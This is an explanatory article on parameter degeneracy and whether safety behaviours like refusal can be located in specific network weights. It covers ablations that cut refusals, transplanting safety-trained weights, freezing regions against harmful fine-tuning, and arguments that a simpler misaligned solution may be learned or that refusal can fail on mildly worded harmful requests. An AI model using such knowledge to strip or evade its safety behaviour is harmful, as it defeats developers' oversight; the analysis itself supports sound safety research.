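# Parameter degeneracy and whether safety properties can be localized in a neural network

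## What it would mean for a safety property to have a place in a network

Parameter degeneracy means that many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, or nearly the same one. It matters to AI safety because much safety research focuses on particular parts of a network. Researchers look for the weights behind a model's refusal of dangerous requests, hold those weights fixed while the rest of the model changes, or hope to inspect them and conclude that the model is safe. This work assumes that a behaviour has a place in the network, which can mean several things.

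### Weights, training and refusal

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the standard arrangement as layers of simple processing units, or neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Technical papers also call the weights parameters, and a parameter setting is a set of values for all of them. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The numbers that flow through the network on a particular input are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed after training.

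Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other words in the text, and a feed-forward part (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each with its own weights.

Training repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Pre-training on very large amounts of text produces a base model with broad knowledge. The model learns to refuse mostly during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Developers show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining. RealSafe-R1-7B, an openly available model, was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. Roughly 10,000 were plainly harmful requests,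 and the rest were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, count as a refusal any explicit rejection that a model gives because it recognises the request as harmful or unethical. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that look dangerous.

A safety property is a fact about behaviour over many inputs. In 2026, for example, Anthropic described the safety of its Claude Opus 5 model by how often it responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it turns down benign ones. Locating such a property means tying it to particular parts of the network, and researchers disagree on how large those parts should be. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, found that published "safety regions" consist of single weights, neurons (which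 they define as a row or column of a weight matrix), whole consecutive layers, or the small add-on matrices that some fine-tuning methods train.

To connect part of a network to a behaviour, researchers have to change the part and measure the behaviour over some set of inputs. The result depends on the change, the inputs and the measure. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Removing between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, cut refusals by 9 to 33%. But the removal may have taken away only the stock phrasing of a refusal and left the decision to refuse in place.

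### Necessary, sufficient, unique

If researchers ablate a group of weights by setting them to zero and the model stops refusing, they have shown that the group is necessary, in the sense that removing it changes the behaviour. Sufficiency is the claim that the group produces the behaviour alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tested sufficiency by zeroing every component outside a proposed subset and checking whether the subset still produced the behaviour. Uniqueness is the claim that nothing else produces the behaviour or, in a stronger version, that nothing else could.

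A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two imaginary circuits. Their method, activation patching, saves some activations from a run on one input and writes them over the matching activations in a run on another. In the first circuit, a component C works only if A and B both work. Corrupting A breaks C, so A is necessary. Repairing only A in a corrupted run leaves C broken, because B is still corrupt, so A is not sufficient. In the second circuit, C works if either A or B does. Repairing A alone restores C, and corrupting A alone has no effect, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

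The either-or arrangement occurs in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda cite "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform it. Something similar happened in the vision-language study, where a first search of one model found 76 safety neurons, and repeated searches found 22 and then 7 more that the dominant ones had masked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the general condition overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Asking for the smallest sufficient part does not decide between A and B, since they are equally small.

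Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the point to refusal. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, a researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. They are also stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about necessity, which they treat as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. An average over many prompts does not establish such a claim. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half used wording that could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

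For refusal, the transplants of Zong and colleagues come close to a proper sufficiency test. They copied chosen weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training, then counted refusals on 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. They chose prompts that the safe model refused and the other answered. The recipient refused 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 when given all the MLP weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, and 5, 2 and 10 when given all the attention weights. So transplanting the MLP weights transfers much of the refusal behaviour, though the rest of the network still comes from the recipient. The MLP transplant also led to over-refusal, on 11 of 30 harmless prompts. In five of six series of transplants, adding another block of safety-trained weights lowered the number of refusals at some point. These experiments don't test necessity, which would require taking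 the weights out of the safe model.

A part can also be largely sufficient for a property but far from necessary. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) studies LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix. It splits what the update contributes into a constant, which is the same for every input, and a remainder that varies. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant alone kept 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. But taking the constant out left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. An experimenter who tested only the constant by itself would have placed the gain there, although removing it might have led them to place the gain in the remainder.

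Uniqueness is the hardest claim to test because there are so many alternatives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made the test manageable by choosing 12 neurons at a time and trying all 4,096 subsets. His models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and whose intermediate step is the hero, Simba. Overwriting the 12 neurons with their activations from the question "who is the main character?" usually made the model prefer Simba. Among the questions where that worked, he found pairs of subsets that shared no neurons and could each flip the preference on their own. Such pairs existed for 3 of 10 questions in one small model, 7 of 10 in a second and 7 of 8 in a third. He identified them from the model's scores for the two answers and did not check them in generated text. On the other hand, he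 searched only within the chosen 12 neurons, so there may be alternatives elsewhere in the network even where he found none.

A separate test by Yavuz, on capital cities, suggests that a network can need certain neurons to answer a question even if they don't store the answer. Zeroing 12 neurons cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But the margin hardly moved when he replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from *other* capital questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the network needs, and he found no evidence that they held anything about the particular city. A group of weights whose removal ends refusal could likewise supply a signal the network needs without storing anything specific to refusal.

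### Two weights and one function

A network with two weights, f(x) = (a + b)x, is enough to show how degeneracy arises. If we train it to equal 6x using squared error, the loss is (a + b − 6)² times the average of x² over the training inputs. The loss is zero whenever a + b = 6, so the perfect solutions form a line in the (a, b) plane. Here are three of them, with the function that remains after setting each weight to zero in turn.

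| Setting (a, b) | Function | After zeroing a | After zeroing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6x | 0 | 6x |
| (3, 3) | 6x | 3x | 3x |
| (0, 6) | 6x | 6x | 0 |

The function is the same in every row, but the role of a differs. At (6, 0) a is both necessary and sufficient, at (3, 3) it contributes half the output, and at (0, 6) it contributes nothing. The starting values of a and b, rather than the task, determine which row training reaches. The slope of the loss is the same for a and b, so gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes both by equal amounts and keeps a − b constant. The starting points (4, −2), (1, 1) and (−2, 4) all compute 2x, but training takes them to (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6), respectively.

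The ablation result at (6, 0) is still correct, since a alone produces the function in that network. But the result describes only that setting of the weights and may not hold after further training. Suppose an engineer freezes a at 6 to protect the function, and someone then fine-tunes the network towards 2x. The weight b, which had no effect when ablated, moves from 0 to −4, and the network loses the original function even though a is still 6.

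All the solutions have the same sum, a + b. The behaviour determines this sum uniquely, which makes it identifiable, but does not determine a or b separately. A constraint that held a + b at 6 would protect the function against any later training, while a constraint on a alone could not. Finding the counterpart of a + b in a network with billions of weights is much harder, and the toy example does not show how to do it.

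### Same function, neighbouring function

Raising a by some amount and lowering b by the same amount leaves f unchanged. This kind of change is a symmetry, and the settings it connects are exactly degenerate. Raising a from 3 to 3.1 without changing b makes the network compute 6.1x, which is a different function but close to the original. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, has a measure called the learning coefficient that takes into account settings that compute nearly the same function as well as those that compute exactly the same one. Exact degeneracy means that the same behaviour can be produced by different weights. A separate worry is that a small change to weights that now produce good behaviour may lead to some other behaviour.

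Large language models have many nearby weight settings that perform better on particular tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random noise to all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often the noisy model beat the original on a given task by a set margin. This happened more often in larger models. Noise that helped with one task tended to hurt others, and Gan and Isola note that some of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning. Gröger and colleagues similarly found that adding one fixed vector per layer, about 40,000 numbers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised average accuracy as much as a LoRA update with 9.2 million parameters. They conclude that the base model already had the abilities. Neither team measured refusal, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that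 harmful behaviours are as close to the original model as useful ones.

### What a location is for

How much these distinctions matter depends on what the location is for. Necessity is very useful to a researcher who wants to *find* the weights behind a behaviour, to study it or switch it off in one particular model, provided no backup takes over. *Protecting* a behaviour from later training requires more. The frozen weights must produce the behaviour, and the weights left free must be unable to undo it. *Verifying* a model by inspection may require the most. An inspector who sees that a is zero and reports that the network cannot compute 6x is wrong at (0, 6). To certify that a dangerous behaviour is absent, the inspector has to rule out every place it could be, which is uniqueness in its strong form.

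Li and colleagues focus mainly on protection and propose three criteria for a safety region. Reliability requires that modifying or constraining the region change how the model responds to safety-related questions. The intervention may be ablation, scaling the weights up or down, or freezing them during harmful fine-tuning. Locality requires that the intervention not affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability requires that different safety datasets, even ones about different kinds of harm, lead to the same region. Earlier work had mostly checked the first two criteria, and none of the four published methods that Li and colleagues tested fully met the third.

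The third criterion is sensible but weaker than uniqueness. In the two-weight network at (6, 0), any dataset with a nonzero input identifies only a, so convergence is perfect. Ablating a destroys the function, so the region also passes that test of reliability, and locality holds trivially because the network has no other ability to damage. Yet freezing a does not protect the function. Li and colleagues also list freezing as a way to test reliability, and that test would reveal the failure. If a region has passed only the ablation test, it may be where the behaviour is now, but freezing it may not preserve the behaviour through the next round of training.

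## How different weights can compute exactly the same function

The network (a + b)x has a line of equivalent settings because only the sum of its weights matters. Large networks also have exact symmetries, most of which follow from their architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. Some only renumber the parts of a network, which has little effect on localization, while others change what an individual weight does.

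### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function with each.

Rescaling works for neurons that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Tripling the input of a ReLU triples its output, so 3 × ReLU(2x) equals 1 × ReLU(6x). We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing what the network computes. Many recent language models instead use SwiGLU feed-forward layers, in which each neuron multiplies two signals together. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that one of the two signals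 allows the same rescaling.

Reordering or rescaling neurons has little effect on localization. If zeroing neuron 17 stops a model from refusing, then after someone moves that neuron to position 42, zeroing neuron 42 has the same effect. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the result of zeroing it either, since c times zero is still zero.

### Mixing inside an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head draws on each position in the text. The value matrix turns the information at those positions into a short list of numbers, and the output matrix passes the list on to the rest of the network. No nonlinear step separates the value and output matrices, so they affect the head's function only through their product. We can therefore insert any invertible matrix (one that another matrix can undo) after the value matrix, and its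 inverse before the output matrix, without changing what the head computes.

A tiny attention head that reads one number x from one position and has two internal numbers can compute 2x with different sets of weights. Value weights (2, 5) produce 2x and 5x, and output weights (1, 0) combine them into 2x. Adding the second internal number to the first changes the value weights to (7, 5). Changing the output weights to (1, −1) undoes the addition, because 7x − 5x = 2x.

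| Output weights | Value weights | Output for x = 1 | After zeroing the second value weight | After removing the whole head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 5) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (7, 5) | 2 | 7 | 0 |

An experimenter studying the first network would call the second value weight useless. In the second network, removing the same weight raises the output from 2 to 7. But removing the whole head has the same effect in both networks.

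The query and key matrices also matter only through their product, but most recent models restrict the mixing between them by using rotary position encoding, which records word order by rotating the queries and keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of internal coordinates, while the value and output matrices can still mix freely. They also prove that, for all but a negligible set of weight settings, an attention layer has no other symmetries except the reordering of its heads.

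Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, adds a second restriction. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all heads in a group must then use the same mixing matrices. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives formulas for the combined effect of both restrictions on queries and keys. For a layer with 32 heads in 8 groups and 128 internal coordinates per head, the number of undetermined query-key parameters falls from 524,288 to 1,024. The layer's value and output matrices still have 131,072 undetermined parameters.

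LoRA updates also have this freedom, since each is a product of two small matrices. This matters for research that looks for a safety region inside those matrices. The table lists the main symmetries and whether zeroing a single weight has the same effect in every equivalent network.

| Part of the network | Change that preserves the function | Same effect from zeroing one weight? |
|---|---|---|
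| Neurons in a layer, or heads in an attention layer | Reorder them along with their weights | Yes, at the new position |
| ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights by c > 0, divide outgoing weights by c | Yes |
| Neuron with tanh, an S-shaped function | Flip the signs of incoming and outgoing weights | Yes |
| Value and output matrices | Insert any invertible matrix and its inverse | No |
| Query and key matrices, no rotary encoding | Insert any invertible matrix and its inverse | No |
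| Query and key matrices, rotary encoding | Rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates | No |
| The two matrices of a LoRA update | Insert any invertible matrix and its inverse | No |
| Softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same vector to the weights of every option | No |

For some architectures, reordering and rescaling don't account for every symmetry. Zhao and colleagues describe additional "hidden" symmetries in ReLU networks. For example, when a = 0, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

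### Watanabe's argument

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, thinks this is a problem for AI alignment. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) starts from the definition of an identifiable model, in which no two parameter settings give the same function. Many classical statistical models are identifiable. For example, the slope of a fitted straight line has one role, and its value explains why the model predicts what it does. Because a neural network's parameters have no such fixed role, Watanabe concludes that checking them cannot show whether the network learned as its designer intended.

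Watanabe argues that merging all equivalent settings into a single object per function fails at singular points, where the merged space generally has infinitely many dimensions.

For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = a × tanh(bx) outputs zero for every x whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form two crossing lines in the (a, b) plane, and merging all settings that compute the same function shrinks both lines to one point, the zero function. If a is then raised slightly above zero, the function becomes a gentle slope when b = 1 and almost a sudden step when b = 100. Each positive b gives a different direction away from the zero function, and no finite number of these directions can be combined to give all the others. Merging therefore gives each function a single point, but there is no short list of coordinates around the zero function for an inspector to read.

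It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Tran and colleagues' theorem excludes exceptional settings of this kind, such as those where two heads have identical query-key products. Training will almost never land exactly on one, but it may end close to one. Watanabe notes that the loss around a trained deep network curves in far fewer directions than there are weights. Exact symmetries probably explain only a small part of this gap. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) reports that, in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, rotations inside attention heads account for 580,608 dimensions of the weight space, about 0.5%.

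### How far the argument reaches

Watanabe's conclusion is too broad if "checking the parameters" means checking all of them together. Each setting of the weights gives only one function, even though many settings give the same one. An inspector who has all the weights can therefore compute what the model does on any input, so non-identifiability doesn't hide a safety property from them. It does prevent them from interpreting one weight without the weights it works with. With billions of weights, that is still a serious obstacle, but it differs from the one Watanabe describes.

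The argument also does not invalidate ablation results. As in the (a + b)x network, they are true causal facts about one particular setting of the weights, though not about every model with the same behaviour. Equivalent models can also respond differently to further training, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights differs between them even though they have the same loss.

Kim tested how much this matters for methods that rank parts of a network by gradient, meaning how steeply the loss changes with their weights. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every prediction the same, but divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Changing c can therefore raise the head's combined score without limit, but can't lower it below a minimum. Kim proves that one can rank the heads in any order by choosing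 a suitable c for each.

Kim rewrote trained text classifiers in this way, confirmed that their predictions had not changed, and ranked the heads again. Across 66 tests on single layers, the top three heads before and after the rewrite typically had only one in common. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one entirely, the top three stayed the same in all 66 tests. In the most extreme pruning test, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier. The lists from the original and rewritten models differed in four heads, and accuracy after pruning was 50.92% with one list and 94.84% with the other.

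Multiplying the size of a weight by the size of its gradient gives an attribution score that rescaling doesn't change, and a score of this type picked the same heads in all 66 tests. But mixing can change the score. In the tiny attention head, the second value weight times the slope of the output with respect to that weight is 5 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 5 × (−1) = −5 in the second.

Mixing preserves the product of the two matrices and anything computed from that product alone. Removing a direction from the combined value-output matrix therefore gives the same result in every equivalent network. Mixing also leaves the function of whole heads and whole layers unchanged, so the transplants of all MLP weights by Zong and colleagues do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Feed-forward neurons are fairly safe to study individually, because the nonlinear step between their incoming and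 outgoing weights rules out general mixing. Mixing is a problem mainly for claims about single weights inside attention heads and single coordinates of a LoRA update. Kim proves that deleting one LoRA coordinate can change the update by an arbitrarily large amount, depending only on how one factors the update into two matrices.

### Whether training picks one version

Training favours some equivalent settings over others. Zhao and colleagues review evidence that both the noise in ordinary training and weight decay push networks towards balanced settings, in which paired weights have similar sizes. Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the tiny attention head, this sum is 30 for the first network and 76 for the second. The lowest possible sum for the same function is 4, reached with output weights (√2, 0) and value weights (√2, 0).

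Real models seem to be close to balanced. Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance the paired matrices in eight public models, so the larger rescalings in the experiments are artificial. Even mild rescalings changed accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but by less than one point on the sentiment task.

Balancing the weights doesn't determine them uniquely, because rotating the internal coordinates leaves the sum of squares unchanged. For example, output weights (1, 1) and value weights (1, 1) also compute 2x with a sum of squares of 4. Setting the second value weight to zero changes this version's output to x, while the (√2, 0) version still computes 2x. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, adjusts its step size for each weight separately, so it treats rotated versions differently and may favour some of them. That would help localization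 only if separate training runs ended up with the same orientation.

Kim points out that common compression methods also rescale or rotate weights after training without changing the function. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the rotations between value and output matrices to make models easier to store at low numerical precision. A list of a model's important weights may be wrong after such a step, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

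### Removing the symmetries

Another option is to design networks with fewer symmetries. Silverstein and colleagues added random vectors, which training does not adjust, to the queries and values of each attention head. These vectors single out a direction in a space where all directions were equivalent. In GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, the change substantially improved the performance of some memory-efficient optimizers. It also made part of each head easier to interpret, because a head could strengthen its attention to a class of words by aligning their keys with the average query vector.

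Tran and colleagues align transformers after training, without changing the architecture, by matching their heads and undoing the mixing inside them. They then test whether the loss stays low along a straight line between the two models' weights. The result depends on the model and its position encoding. A safety researcher could use this alignment to check whether a behaviour is located in different parts of two models or the parts are only numbered differently. Alignment cannot make the locations match if the models use different circuits.

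Neurons may not have fixed roles even in a network without exact symmetries. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers in which each neuron had a different set of weights fixed at zero, so no two neurons were formally interchangeable. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks still gave poor results unless the researchers first matched up the neurons, just as with ordinary networks. This happens because real inputs are redundant. A neuron with no connection to one pixel can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels, and so can still fill another neuron's role.

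Fixing some weights at large random values worked better. A neuron then needs much larger trainable weights to take over another neuron's role, and training tends not to produce large weights. But the effect depended on the data. Averaging two such networks lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on artificial data that varied in 32 independent directions, and by 46.4 points on data that varied in only two. Bürgin and colleagues also argue that the more firmly the fixed weights determine each neuron's role, the less freedom the network has to learn new features.

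## How singular learning theory measures degeneracy

Exact symmetries account for only part of the degeneracy in a trained network's weights, because many weight settings that are not related by a symmetry still give nearly the same outputs. Singular learning theory measures both kinds of degeneracy with one number, the learning coefficient.

### Volume and loss

Singular learning theory measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient λ, which is low when degeneracy is high. The coefficient describes how fast a region of weight space shrinks as a small loss allowance, ε, is reduced. The region contains all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is less than ε above the network's own. For small ε, its volume V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ. Some regions also have a factor that depends on log(1/ε), which doesn't change λ. Halving ε multiplies the volume by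 about 2 to the power −λ, so when λ is low, most of the region remains after each halving.

If a network has one weight and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0 to λ.

If the loss for two weights a and b is a² + b², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Training the network f(x) = (a + b)x to equal 6x constrains only the sum of its two weights. The loss is (a + b − 6)², up to a constant factor, and the low-loss region is a strip along the line a + b = 6. Within any bounded part of the plane, the strip's length hardly depends on ε and its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

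| Loss | Region with loss below ε | λ | Half the rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| Does not depend on w | Every w | 0 | 0 |
| a² + b² | Disc of area πε | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b − 6)² | Strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | Cross of area proportional to ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 0 at the centre |

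The last column uses a more familiar measure, the rank of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves around a setting, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. If the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, λ is half the rank. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) points out that this relationship fails when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic or when the set of perfect solutions crosses itself. For example, a loss of w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, and so does a loss that doesn't depend on w at all, so the Hessian is the same for both.

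The cross occurs in the network a × tanh(bx) from the previous section. If we train it to output zero, its loss near a = b = 0 is approximately a²b² times a constant. All second derivatives are zero at the centre, so the Hessian does not show any constraint on the weights. Moving a or b alone away from the centre leaves the function unchanged, but moving both changes it.

### The trade between accuracy and simplicity

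Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every weight setting and, as data arrive, moves probability towards the settings that predict the data well. A region of settings can end up with a high probability because its best members fit well or because it contains very many settings that fit nearly as well. The free energy combines the two:

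free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss of the best setting in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 50, and another has a loss of 0.099 and a coefficient of 200. The second fits slightly better but is more complex. It has the lower free energy once 0.001 × n exceeds 150 × log n, at about 2.2 million examples.

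| Training examples | Free energy, simpler solution | Free energy, more complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 12,203 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 101,763 |
| 2,200,000 | 220,730 | 220,721 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,806 | 993,224 |

The odds between the two solutions are the exponential of the difference, so the preference is overwhelming outside a narrow band. With a million examples, the learner gives almost no weight to the more accurate solution.

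Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this calculation to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They suppose that the misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one. Developers with too few examples might then get the misaligned solution even if the aligned behaviour is the unique best solution for their training data. They consider this worry realistic because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that complies on most training inputs may need fewer effective parameters. They add that pruning and other compression methods, which give up some performance to reduce complexity, could make the problem worse.

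The result depends heavily on the size of the dataset. RealSafe-R1-7B was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. With that many examples and the same gap of 150 between the coefficients, the complex solution would need a loss about 0.096 lower to be preferred, nearly a hundred times the advantage in the example. This calculation is only an illustration, because fine-tuning starts from a trained model and is not Bayesian.

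Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers as evidence that ordinary training shows a similar pattern. The transformers learned linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution with a low estimated coefficient and later settled on one with a higher coefficient. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself imply a preference for misalignment. The argument relies on the assumption that aligned behaviour is the more complex option, which is plausible but is not a result of singular learning theory.

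### Equal loss and different behaviour

Another part of their argument does not depend on any assumption about complexity. Solutions with the same training loss can behave differently on inputs the training data did not cover, which is called underspecification.

A variant of the two-weight network illustrates this. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and let k be 1 for a request with alarming wording and 0 otherwise. The network computes the score ah + bk and refuses when it is above 4. Suppose the harmful requests in the training data are exactly the ones with alarming wording, and the target score is 6 for those requests and 0 for the rest. The loss again depends only on a + b.

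| Setting (a, b) | Training loss | Harmful request, mild wording | Harmless request, alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0 | Score 6, refuses | Score 0, answers |
| (3, 3) | 0 | Score 3, answers | Score 3, answers |
| (0, 6) | 0 | Score 0, answers | Score 6, refuses |

The learning coefficient is 1/2 at all three settings, so the free energy gives no reason to expect the safe one. Weight decay would favour (3, 3) because it has the smallest sum of squares, but at that setting the model fails to refuse a politely worded harmful request.

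Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing and evaluation alone cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, and that alignment requires a mathematical understanding of how data shape a network's internal structure. They concede that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach. They also discuss the objection that empirical methods have worked so far and may keep working. They respond that engineers built steam engines by trial and error but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures led to fatal accidents. This parallel shows only that theory has sometimes become necessary. Underspecification is the stronger argument, although a tester who knew to separate harm from alarming wording could distinguish the three settings without examining the weights.

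### Comparing functions instead of losses

Two networks can also have the same average loss but give different answers to the *training* inputs, if they make their mistakes on different examples. The ordinary learning coefficient counts both as equally good. Bushnaq and colleagues want to count only parameter settings that give the same outputs, so they propose a behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original over the training inputs. The theory also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, but training often stops before reaching one. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because it is always zero for the original network, which is the lowest possible value.

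The behavioural loss would not distinguish the three refusal settings, because they give identical scores on every training input. To tell them apart, someone would have to include harmful requests without alarming wording, or harmless requests with it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measure the coefficient at a chosen value of ε, whereas the standard definition lets ε shrink to zero. In that limit, even the faintest effect of a weight on the loss counts, including noise in the trained network that isn't worth explaining. Formally, λ(ε) is ε times the derivative of log V(ε) with respect to ε, which is the slope of log volume against log loss at that point. The effective parameter count is twice this value, computed from the behavioural loss. The count is 2 for an ordinary two-weight bowl and 1 for (a + b)x.

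The paper's example is a single weight with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Both terms equal c⁴ when w = c. For ε well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, so the volume is about 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is about 1/4. For ε well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, so the volume is about 2√ε/c and the coefficient is about 1/2. The paper gives the threshold as c^(1/4), which appears to be a mistake. With c = 0.1, the change happens around ε = 0.0001, whereas c^(1/4) is 0.56. The coefficient is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, exactly 1/3 at ε = 0.0002 and 0.495 at ε = 0.000001.

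Choosing ε is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it should depend on the question, and that someone comparing several training runs might use the variation between runs. The choice is difficult for safety because dangerous behaviour may be rare. Suppose that moving a weight by w changes the output by w on one training input in a million and has no effect on the others. The behavioural loss is then w²/1,000,000. If ε is 0.0001 and we consider changes of up to 5 in either direction, the loss stays below ε for all of them. The effective parameter count therefore excludes this weight, even though it controls the response to the rare input.

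### Sources of degeneracy inside a network

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three internal patterns that free some of the weights. They do not think the list is complete.

One source of degeneracy is redundancy in the activations that enter a layer. In the refusal example, h always equals k on the training data, so the next layer can move weight from one to the other. Each exact linear relation among a layer's activations frees one weight for every neuron in the next layer. Approximate relations also count if the leftover variation is below about √ε.

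Some combination of a layer's outputs may also have no effect on the later layers. The weights that produce this combination can then change, at least slightly, without affecting the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues find these cases by looking for linear relations among the gradients passed back to the layer. Higher-order effects can still restrict the weights, for the same reason that w⁴ restricts w.

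The remaining pattern involves ReLU neurons that Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronized because they are active on exactly the same training inputs. On those inputs the neurons act like a linear layer, so their signals can mix much as the internal numbers of an attention head do, although feed-forward neurons generally cannot mix this way. Zeroing one of their weights can then have different effects in equivalent versions of the network. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom in their value and output matrices.

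### From the whole network to its parts

The learning coefficient of a whole network is a single number, so it cannot be used to locate degeneracy within the network. Several groups have developed versions for chosen weights or data.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) hold most of the network fixed and measure the coefficient for the remaining weights, such as those of one attention head. They can also replace the training data with a narrower set, such as computer code. Nobody can compute volumes directly in spaces this large, so the researchers take a random walk from the trained weights. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, random noise and a pull back towards the start. Each constrained direction adds about the same amount to the average rise in loss along the walk, so that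 average rise, suitably scaled, estimates the coefficient.

They tested this on a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Some of its heads are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. Others mostly memorise common phrases. They plotted each head's coefficient over training, and clustering algorithms sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that follow simple rules ended with low coefficients, and the coefficients were higher for heads that had memorised more phrases. Two induction heads finished with almost the same coefficient, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when it was measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and the examples most affected by ablating it had more punctuation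 and other syntax. The method relies heavily on the shape of the curves during training, which someone who has only the finished model can't see.

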